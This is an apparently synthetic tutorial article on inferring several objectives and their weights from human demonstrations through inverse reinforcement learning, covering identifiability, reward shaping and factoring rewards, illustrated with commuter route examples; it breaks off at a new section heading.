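# Inferring Several Objectives from Human Demonstrations When No Reward Function Is Given

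## What it means to infer several objectives from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the program starts with recorded behaviour, which we assume was good by some reward function, and searches for that function. In multi-objective IRL, the person has several goals at once, so the program has to find a reward function for each goal and how the person combines them.

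Driving shows why it is useful to infer several objectives from behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) explain that a highway driver has to balance keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Writing a reward function means assigning a weight to each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the reward for driving well. In their experience, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

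In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) repeat the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for inferring a reward instead of just copying actions. A small change in the surroundings can make a copied rule of action useless, while the reward usually still applies. If one road closes, the driver's old sequence of turns no longer works, but the driver still wants to get home quickly and cheaply.

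The person or program whose behaviour the learner records is the demonstrator. Many papers write "expert", which can flatter the person in the recordings.

### Decisions with several objectives

Nearly all of this work models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (for a driver, the junction the car has reached), a set of actions (the roads leading out of it), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as a single trip.

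An ordinary MDP also has one reward function. With several objectives, each objective has a reward function of its own, so every action earns a reward vector **r** with one entry per objective. Add up these vectors along a trajectory, discounting as you go, average over everything chance might do, and the result is the policy's return vector:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Big]$$

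Suppose a commuter can drive to work through the city or by motorway, and wants to spend less time and use less fuel. Each route has a return vector of time and fuel, in scaled units, and both values are negative because the commuter wants less of each. The city route is quicker but uses more fuel, so its vector is (−1.8, −2.0), while the motorway's is (−2.1, −1.2).

A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defines it the same way for losses, where smaller is better. Both routes are Pareto-optimal because each does better than the other on one objective. A detour scoring (−2.2, −2.1) would not be, since the city route is better on both time and fuel. The return vectors of all the Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front, which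 has only two points if the commuter always takes the same route.

To choose between those two points, the commuter needs weights, which are non-negative numbers that set how much each objective counts. The weights usually sum to one, though only their ratio affects which route is best. A combination rule then turns the returns into a single ranking. The common rule is the weighted sum, which multiplies each return by its weight and adds the results. For example, the commuter might give time twice as much weight as fuel.

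| Route | Time | Fuel | 2 × time + 1 × fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The commuter chooses the motorway even though time has twice the weight of fuel. The city route is 0.3 better on time, which counts as 0.6 after doubling, but 0.8 worse on fuel. The commuter would switch to the city only if the ratio of the time weight to the fuel weight exceeded 8 to 3. A neighbour who sees the car join the motorway every morning would be wrong to conclude that its driver cares more about fuel than time. To infer anything about the weights, the neighbour needs to know how much the two routes differ in time and fuel.

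Weighted sums are popular partly because they are easy to work with. Averaging and weighting can be done in either order, so a policy's value under the combined reward is *w*·μ(π), the dot product of the weights and the return vector. People may well combine goals in other ways, for instance by requiring a minimum level of one goal before considering the next, and then a weighted sum misdescribes their preferences.

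### Inferring a single reward function

Methods for several objectives borrow most of their machinery from methods for one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by characterising every reward function under which an observed policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a reward *R* that depends only on the state. Use the label *a*₁ for whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state, and let *P*ₐ(*i*) be the row of transition probabilities out of state *i* under action *a*. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every state *i* and every other action *a*,

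$$\big(P_{a_1}(i)-P_a(i)\big)\,(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0$$

The inverse matrix times *R* is the long-run value of each state if the demonstrator keeps behaving the same way. The first bracket compares where the two actions lead. So the inequality requires that departing from the demonstrator's usual behaviour for one action never leads to a higher long-run value.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added further criteria. Among the rewards that pass, their linear programme picks the one with the largest total gap in value between the demonstrated action and the best alternative, minus a penalty on the reward's overall size, with a cap on how large its values can be. Komanduru and Honorio describe these as choices that make the solution unique. The choices are sensible, but the demonstrator's behaviour provides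 no evidence for them. People also make mistakes, and a single one can rule out every interesting reward. Dong relaxes the programme so that the demonstrated action may be worse than an alternative in some states, but penalises this.

The inequality also requires knowing the demonstrator's action in every state, but recordings usually cover only a few states. Ng and Russell had a variant for sampled trajectories. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it replaces the separate reward for each state with a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurement of the state, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something.

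Abbeel and Ng took up that form and noticed that an imitator can get by without the weights. Call the expected discounted total of each feature the policy's feature expectations. The formula is the one for the return vector, with features in place of objectives, so μ will do for both. If the learner's μ(π) lies within a distance ε of the demonstrator's μ_E, then for any weights *w* of length at most one,

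$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\;\le\;\|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

Whatever the true weights are, the learner loses at most ε. The procedure for getting that close goes like this:

1. Estimate μ_E by averaging the discounted features over the recorded trajectories, and start from an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
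3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights by reinforcement learning, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

At the end, the learner mixes the collected policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features close to μ_E. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds needed grows only a little faster than the number of features. They also stress that the weights found along the way may not be the demonstrator's. This hardly matters for imitation, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know how a driver trades time against fuel, because the weights describe that trade-off.

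Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment is still encouraging. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane), "right lane nasty" (drive off the road on the right, and return to hit cars) and "middle lane" (stay there and ignore everyone). Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced each style. The "right lane nasty" and "middle lane" demonstrations had the same collision feature value, 0.06, but the method gave them different collision weights. The weight was 0.11 for the nasty style, the largest of the six printed for it, and 0.01 for the middle-lane style, compared with 0.81 for being in the middle lane. Crash counts alone could not have distinguished these two styles, but the method could because it compares what the driver did with what else the driver might have done.

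Feature matching leaves a loose end, since many different policies and mixtures can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from statistics: of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the recorded features on average, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing further. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution gives a trajectory ζ the probability

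$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

where *f*_ζ is the total of each feature along the trajectory, θ holds the weights, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The demonstrator no longer has to be perfect. With weights of 2 and 1 on time and fuel, the commuter takes the motorway 55% of the time and the city 45%. Double both weights and the motorway's share rises to 60%. So in this model the overall size of the weights matters too (it measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option), and researchers do not force them to sum to one.

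Fitting means choosing θ to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, has a simple form:

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

Here *f̃* is the average of the features in the recordings, and the sum is the average that the current weights predict. Suppose the commuter took the motorway on seven mornings out of ten. The observed average is then (−2.01, −1.44), while weights of 2 and 1 predict (−1.96, −1.56). Subtracting the predicted average from the observed one gives (−0.05, +0.12), so the next step lowers the weight on time a little and raises the weight on fuel. Fitting stops when the model also gives the motorway a probability of 70%, which many pairs of weights can achieve.

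The sum is easy to compute with two routes, but a real map has far too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected number of visits to each state under the model. They first work backwards from the possible end points to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to add up the visits. When actions have uncertain outcomes, they use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

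The test data covered 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, with more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On trips not used for fitting, the route the model rated most likely shared an average of 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that chose the fastest route reached 72%. Saving time seems to explain most of these drivers' choices, and other considerations explain a smaller part.

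It is harder to say what those other considerations were. Ziebart and colleagues supposed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but the 22 features they measured were miles of each kind of road and counts of each kind of turn. The learned weights equate a hard left turn to a number of seconds, without separating the part due to danger from the part due to fuel. The features are therefore not yet objectives, even though both enter the algebra in the same way.

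Maximum-entropy IRL in this form needs features chosen by hand and known transition probabilities. Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, works without either. It trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a step from state *s* by action *a* to state *s′* came from the demonstrator or from the policy:

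$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

In each round, the current policy produces trajectories, the discriminator learns to separate them from the recorded ones, and the policy then learns to maximize the reward log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which equals *f* − log π. The function *g* is the reward the researcher wants to recover. The *h* terms absorb bonuses for moving towards good states, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a closely related method, uses an unrestricted discriminator that outputs one half everywhere once training succeeds, so no reward can be recovered from it. Fu and colleagues found that the two methods were about equal at plain imitation, but that their method did far better when the learned reward was used in a changed environment.

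### One reward for people who differ

All of these methods fit one reward function to a set of demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues did this knowingly, fitting the taxi drivers' "collective" utility function. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, object that real demonstrations tend to come from a mixed population, in which drivers differ in how cautious or aggressive they are and in whether they want the shortest route or a scenic one.

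A single reward fitted to two people's behaviour may describe neither of them. Suppose two people share the commuter's car and choose between the same two routes. One is always in a hurry, weighs time against fuel at 5 to 1, and takes the city route. The other weighs them equally and takes the motorway. If each makes half the trips, a single maximum-entropy reward has to make the two routes equally likely, so it has to score them equally. Unless both weights are zero, the ratio of time to fuel is then 8 to 3. This reward describes someone with no preference between the routes, although both drivers have one.

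Now a country road opens, with a return vector of (−1.9, −1.65). Under the fitted reward's 8 to 3 weighting, it scores −20.15, against −20.4 for each of the old routes, so it ranks first. But the hurried driver would still choose the city route (−11.0 against −11.15 for the country road), and the thrifty driver would still choose the motorway (−3.3 against −3.55). The single reward predicted the car's past trips correctly on average, but its top-ranked route is now one that neither driver would choose.

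### What may be unknown

How to avoid this depends on what the learner knows at the start, and papers labelled multi-objective IRL make quite different assumptions about that.

In the simplest case, only the weights on the objectives are unknown. The objectives themselves are already defined, for example as travel time and fuel use, and the learner knows which demonstrator made each trip. Inferring each demonstrator's weights is then a separate single-reward problem with the objectives as features, and maximum-entropy IRL applies without modification. Abbeel and Ng's experiment with five driving styles was close to this case, since they knew which style each recording showed and fitted each style separately.

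The objectives may be unknown too. Fuel use can be read from a gauge, but safety and comfort cannot, and two people can agree that safety matters when nobody has written down which manoeuvres count as safe. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with only the names of the relevant values. Their program has to learn a reward function for each name and each agent's weights, using both demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of trajectories. One of their two test cases is route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, where a route that is good by one value tends to be good by another, so it is hard to tell which value influenced the driver's choice. A more basic difficulty is that behaviour reflects objectives and weights only in combination, so a learner can double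 an objective, halve its weight, and predict exactly the same trips.

The two people sharing a car leave one log of trips that doesn't record who made each one. Shah and colleagues built a small version of this problem by shuffling together, without labels, ten trajectories from a simulated walker who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks. The learner has to sort the trajectories into groups and find the intention behind each group, meaning the single combined reward function that its members serve. The two tasks depend on each other, since each is easy once the other is done.

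Finally, the learner may not know how many objectives there are, or how many kinds of demonstrator. These numbers are separate. Commuters who all care about time and fuel could fall into three groups that weigh the two differently, or into three hundred. Shah and colleagues fix both numbers in advance. Adding objectives or groups never worsens the best achievable fit to the recordings, because an extra objective can take a weight of zero and an extra group can duplicate an existing one. A learner that isn't given these numbers therefore needs a criterion other than fit to decide when to stop adding them.

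## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about the objectives

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. With enough recorded trips, a learner can estimate a driver's policy almost exactly, but the driver's reward is still not identifiable, because many rewards lead to the same policy. With several objectives, different weights on the same objectives can also lead to the same choices, and different objectives with different weights can add up to the same reward.

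### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) group the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour, with changes of units, since no evidence could ever settle either. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states therefore describe the same preferences. (This assumes a task that never ends. If a trip ends on arrival, an extra point for every road driven favours routes with more roads.)

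Other ambiguities are more serious because the rewards differ but lead to the same behavior in the observed environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It might also like a square *y* on the way, but an observer can't tell until they see the agent in a maze where the paths to *x* and *y* separate.

Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious family of equivalent rewards in 1999. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and change the reward for going from *s* to *s′* by action *a* as follows:

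$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. The demonstrator receives a bonus on reaching a state and pays it back on leaving, so along a whole trajectory the changes cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The remainder depends only on the starting state, which the demonstrator's actions cannot affect. If the task has an end state, that state's potential must be zero.

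Suppose a driver takes road A or B from home to a bridge, then road C or D from the bridge to the office. Roads A, B, C and D give rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, with no discounting. Assigning a potential of 3 to the bridge and 0 to home and the office adds 3 to the rewards for A and B and subtracts 3 from those for C and D, so the rewards become 5, 4, −2 and −3. Every route keeps the same total (A then C still gives 3), so no record of these trips can show which of the two sets of rewards the driver has.

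How much freedom is left in total? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this for a demonstrator who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of the action choices. Such a demonstrator takes better actions more often, but takes every action sometimes. Suppose the learner knows the policy π, the transition probabilities *P*, the discount factor and λ. The rewards that fit are then exactly those of the form

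$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where *v* can be any function of the state. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward contains *nk* numbers. The policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to one. So one number per state is missing. In the bridge example, the policy gives the learner two numbers (one at home and one at the bridge) from which to work out four rewards.

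*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that different reward functions can generate demonstrations with identical distributions, so no estimator can distinguish them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, and adds that demonstrations also leave rewards undetermined in states the demonstrator never visits.

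A demonstrator who never makes a mistake reveals even less. A perfect driver takes A and then C every morning, and would do the same if the rewards were 200, 1, 50 and 0. If the driver instead chooses each road with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, they take A on 73% of mornings, and the learner can infer that A is worth exactly one point more than B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that randomness of this kind narrows the possible rewards much more than flawless behaviour does. But the learner has to know the formula behind the randomness, and people rarely follow one.

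### Why a changed environment matters

Shaping does no harm while the roads stay the same, but it can cause wrong predictions when they change. Suppose a new link takes road B straight to the office, bypassing the bridge. With true rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 for roads A, B, C and D, the driver still prefers A then C, which earns 3 points against 1 for B. A program that has learned rewards of 5, 4, −2 and −3 would predict a switch to B, which now scores 4 against 3, because B's learned reward still includes a 3-point bonus for reaching the bridge. Subtracting the bonus would correct the prediction, but the old trips don't show how much of each reward is bonus.

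If rewards depend on how an action turns out, a reward inferred from demonstrations can fail more badly when the transition probabilities change. Say a driver looks for street parking and has an even chance of finding a space. The reward might be +4 for finding one and −2 for not finding one, or the other way round. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the chance of a space rises to 90%, the averages become 3.4 and −1.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, for any average reward you choose, some reward that fits the old behaviour gives the action that average. If the reward depends only on the state and action, and not on the next state, this ambiguity disappears but shaping remains.

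The remedy is to observe an agent with the same reward in more than one environment. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities at will, and an agent whose reward depends only on the state. The experimenter has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until the best and worst states are known. For every other state, the agent can then either stay there permanently or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Its choice shows whether the state is worth more or less than the gamble. A binary search over α measures each state's worth to within ε, and the number of environments needed grows only as log(*d*/ε) for *d* states.

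An experimenter can't freely rearrange a real city, so Amin and Singh also tested one who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many set-ups they tried produced estimates that were off by more than 5 points for some square, on average. They found it effective to keep adding mazes, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as they could.

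Cao and colleagues show that if two demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors, or face sufficiently different transition probabilities, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Different discount factors help because reward shaping can offset a bonus now with a penalty later, and the size of the penalty needed depends on the discount factor γ. A bonus and penalty that cancel out for a patient demonstrator therefore don't cancel out for an impatient one.

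Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "sufficiently different" into a test that a computer can run. The formula from Cao and colleagues gives the shared reward twice, once from each demonstrator's policy, and the two versions must agree for every state and action. That gives *nk* linear equations in 2*n* unknowns, which are the values of the *n* states to each demonstrator. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

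$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^{1}_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^{2}_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^{1}_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^{2}_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

Here *P*ⁱₐ is the transition matrix for action *a* in environment *i*. The rank cannot reach 2*n*, because the constant does not affect behaviour. The condition held in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments that Rolland and colleagues tried, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held on a grid of 100 squares when they changed only how often the agent slipped, or only the discount factor. It would fail in the original bridge example if only the discount factor changed, because both roads from home lead to the bridge and the discount factor does not affect the choice between them.

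Passing the test does not guarantee an accurate reward estimate in practice. Cao and colleagues point out that if two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

Some rewards cannot be identified however many demonstrators the learner watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather. A driver's choice of roads would not show whether they value every sunny day at five points or at nothing. This gap is harmless as long as driving doesn't affect the weather. In one of their experiments, wind pushed an agent around a grid. The reward recovered from four demonstrators was visibly wrong, yet it led to the right policy under a new pattern of wind. Rolland and colleagues also show that the known environments are enough for a new one exactly when watching a demonstrator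 there would add no further information about the reward.

These recovery theorems all assume that the demonstrators share one reward. For the two people who share a car but weigh time and fuel differently, the combined equations would usually have no solution, so the learner needs to see each person in two environments. The weeks before and after a road closure could provide these. Rolland and colleagues note that one demonstrator adapting to a changing environment gives the same information as two demonstrators with the same reward in different environments.

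### Working with the whole set of possible rewards

Often no second environment is available, so recent work keeps the whole feasible set, meaning all the rewards that fit the evidence. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build this set from several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the learner has a limit on how far that person's return falls short of the best possible, and it keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and is sure to shrink it if they spend enough time on actions nobody has tried before and their limit is tight enough. If the demonstrators cover the right behaviour, the set can narrow towards the right rewards even when none of them is close to optimal. This method too assumes one true reward, so it would treat a hurried driver as a poor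 example of a thrifty one, even though the hurried driver has different priorities.

The learner still has to act, and different actions may be optimal under different rewards in the set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the option whose worst loss over the set is smallest, and use that loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the task. The ambiguity doesn't matter for that task if the loss is small, but if it's large, the learner needs more evidence or has to settle for a weaker guarantee.

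Planning for the worst case can be too cautious, and picking an arbitrary reward that fits the demonstrations is risky. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the policy that does best on average across the rewards that fit. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so this is the best policy for the average reward. Deciding what to average over is difficult because the feasible set is unbounded. They show that the usual choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Their alternative removes that bias and gives a formula for the average. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the set by assuming that the reward is sparse, with few non-zero entries,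 or has low rank.

### What a choice reveals about known objectives

Much of the ambiguity disappears if the learner already knows the objectives and only has to find the weights. In the commuter example, the city route has returns of (−1.8, −2.0) for time and fuel, and the motorway has (−2.1, −1.2). If *w* is the weight on time and 1 − *w* the weight on fuel, the motorway is better when *w*/(1 − *w*) < 8/3, or *w* < 8/11. A commuter who takes the motorway and isn't indifferent therefore reveals only that *w* is below 8/11. The commuter may care only about fuel (*w* = 0) or give time more than twice the weight of fuel (*w* = 0.7). If the commuter always takes the better route, observing a thousand more mornings on the motorway would not narrow this range.

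The remaining uncertainty about *w* affects predictions once the country road opens, with returns of (−1.9, −1.65). The country road beats the motorway when *w* is above 9/13, or about 0.69, and beats the city when *w* is below 7/9, or about 0.78. Under most weights that fit the motorway trips, the commuter would stay on the motorway, but under those between 0.69 and 0.73, the commuter would switch to the country road. If the commuter is then seen staying on the motorway, the upper bound on *w* falls to 0.69. A lower bound requires the commuter to reject an option that saves fuel but takes longer. If the commuter also turned down a slow road with returns of (−2.6, −1.0), *w* would have to be above 2/7, or about 0.29.

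For any number of objectives, the weights under which a policy π is optimal are

$$C(\pi)=\big\{\,w\ge 0:\; w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi')\big)\ge 0\ \text{ for every policy } \pi'\,\big\}$$

This set is a cone, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves every inequality true. Requiring the weights to sum to one reduces it to a slice, which for the commuter is the interval from 0 to 8/11. The learner can find the cone without listing every policy, because Ng and Russell's condition for optimality is linear in the reward. Substituting a weighted sum of known objectives into that condition gives one linear inequality in the weights for each state and alternative action.

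The width of the cone depends on the alternatives. Kim and colleagues describe the feasible rewards as a normal cone: the directions in which the demonstrator's behaviour lies furthest out among everything achievable. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable return vectors form a shape with flat sides and corners. Many directions have the same corner as their furthest point, so a demonstrator at a corner reveals only a range of weights. On a smooth curve, each point has a single direction. Suppose a driver chooses a cruising speed *v*, with a travel time of 1/*v* and fuel use of *v*² in suitable units. Minimising *w*/*v* + (1 − *w*)*v*² gives

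$$\frac{w}{1-w}=2v^3$$

A driver who cruises at 1 has a time weight of 0.67, and one who cruises at 0.9 has a time weight of 0.59. An observer can therefore work out the exact weight from a driver's speed, but only bounds on it from the choice of route.

Randomness also turns bounds into equations. In the maximum-entropy model, a commuter who takes the motorway on 70% of mornings has weights that satisfy

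$$-0.3\,\theta_{\text{time}}+0.8\,\theta_{\text{fuel}}=\log(7/3)\approx 0.85$$

Weights of (0, 1.06) and (2, 1.81) both fit. The first pair describes a driver who doesn't care about time, and the second describes one who gives time slightly more weight than fuel. The learner needs another equation from a choice that trades the two objectives at a different rate. The country road provides one, because it differs from the city by (−0.1, +0.35), which isn't a multiple of (−0.3, +0.8). In general, the options must differ in as many independent directions as there are objectives. If every route were equally scenic, for example, the driver's choices wouldn't show how much the driver cares about scenery. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when one environment lacks some of the directions needed, ambiguity can remain even with unlimited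 feedback.

Shaping can still cause ambiguity if one of the objectives is itself a shaping term. Suppose an objective gives a point for every metre closer to the office and loses one for every metre farther away. Every route from home to the office earns the same total, so the demonstrations can't reveal the weight on this objective, even if it seems like something drivers would want.

Knowing what the objectives are usually helps a great deal in identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues show this with a model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The firm's productivity changes regardless of what the firm does, so no number of demonstrators could identify an arbitrary reward. With two environments, the matrix in their test had rank 552, short of the required 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment.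 The test for known features required a rank of 803, which the environments met. The three weights, 1, 1 and −1, were then exactly identifiable, with no unknown additive constant.

### When objectives and weights are both unknown

Now suppose that the learner has recovered each demonstrator's combined reward perfectly, with no shaping left to worry about. Put these rewards in a matrix **R**, with a row for each demonstrator and a column for each state and action. If everyone uses a weighted sum of the same *k* objectives, then **R** = **WO**, where the rows of **W** are the demonstrators' weights and the rows of **O** are the objectives. For any invertible *k* × *k* matrix **M**,

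$$\mathbf{R}=\mathbf{W}\mathbf{O}=(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{M})(\mathbf{M}^{-1}\mathbf{O})$$

so **WM** and **M**⁻¹**O** explain the rewards just as well. The matrix **M** mixes the old objectives into new ones, and the weights change to compensate. Doubling an objective and halving its weight is the simplest case.

One might hope that requiring non-negative weights and rewards would leave only one answer. It doesn't. Suppose one driver's rewards for three roads are (3, 1, 2) and another's are (1, 3, 2). Then

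$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1&2\\1&3&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1&2\\1&3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

In the middle expression, both drivers care about the same two objectives and lean opposite ways, three to one. In the last, each driver has a single objective and gives the other's no weight. Every number is non-negative and each driver's weights sum to one in both versions. The mixing matrix that connects them does contain negative numbers:

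$$\mathbf{M}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

There is also a continuous range of answers. For any *t* from 1 to 2, the objectives (2 + *t*, 2 − *t*, 2) and (2 − *t*, 2 + *t*, 2) reproduce both drivers' rewards if each driver gives the favoured objective a weight of ½ + 1/(2*t*). If *t* is below 1, one weight is negative. Values above 2 make one reward in each objective negative, but the drivers' behaviour gives no reason to exclude them, since adding a constant to every reward changes nothing when all trips have the same length. At *t* = 10, adding 8 to every reward gives objectives of (20, 0, 10) and (0, 20, 10), with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The same two drivers then seem to agree almost completely about how to balance two sharply opposed goals. So a statement like "this driver puts 75% of the weight on safety" has no meaning unless something other than the drivers' behaviour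 defines safety.

Every version gives the same predictions for these two drivers, even on new roads, because their combined rewards are the same in each. A third driver halfway between them also has the same rewards, (2, 2, 2), in every version. But the versions give different rewards for people outside the range of the demonstrators. Someone who cares only about the first objective has rewards of (4, 0, 2) in one version and (3, 1, 2) in another. Algorithms that factor rewards therefore need a further assumption to determine **M**, such as that one demonstrator cares about only one objective. Extra evidence, such as the comparisons that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use, can also help.

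### How many objectives behaviour can show

A single demonstrator who uses a weighted sum with fixed weights provides only one row of **R**. Whatever the roads look like, that person ranks policies by their return under the single reward

$$r_w=w_1r_1+\dots+w_kr_k$$

A driver who weighs time at 2 and fuel at 1 acts exactly like someone with a single goal, minimizing the weighted sum of the two. Amin and Singh's experimenter, who could redesign the whole road network, could measure that sum as precisely as they liked but would still have no basis for splitting it into time and fuel. A learner can identify two objectives from behaviour alone only if the weights differ between people or change over time in one person, or if the demonstrator combines the objectives in some way other than a weighted sum.

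Even a large group of demonstrators may reveal fewer objectives than it has. If everyone gives comfort and safety equal weight, the two always appear together, so they act as a single objective. The rank of **R** (the number of linearly independent rows) cannot exceed the number of demonstrators or the number of objectives.

Counting the independent rows works only if the rows are right, and shaping affects each row separately. Suppose two drivers in the bridge example have the same rewards, (2, 1, 1, 0), but the learner recovers (2, 1, 1, 0) for one and (5, 4, −2, −3) for the other. Both vectors fit the trips perfectly, but they are independent, so the learner would find two objectives where there is one. Conversely, if these two vectors really were separate objectives, every mixture of them would produce the same trips, and they would look like a single objective. Behaviour can show how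 many objectives there are only when any that differ just by shaping are counted as one.

Normalising all rewards by the same convention solves the counting problem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how a normalisation constraint picks out one reward from all those that fit a policy. For example, the learner could set the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. With roads B and D as references, both drivers' rewards become (1, 0, 1, 0), and the false second objective disappears. This convention is linear, so a weighted sum of objectives is still a weighted sum after normalisation.

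The number of objectives a learner infers can depend on the convention it uses to choose among rewards that explain the same behaviour. For example, setting *v* to zero in the formula from Cao and colleagues makes the reward proportional to the logarithm of the policy, which is easy to compute. Suppose two commuters differ only in how reliably they choose the better route, taking the motorway on 70% and 55% of mornings. With λ = 1, their rewards for the motorway and the city are (−0.36, −1.20) and (−0.60, −0.80). These vectors are linearly independent, which suggests two objectives. If the learner sets the city's reward to zero instead, the vectors are (0.85, 0) and (0.20, 0), which are multiples of each other, so one objective is enough. This second convention gives the right count, but the choice of which action to set to zero is arbitrary, and predictions for a changed road network can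 depend on it.

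## Sorting unlabelled demonstrations by the reward behind them

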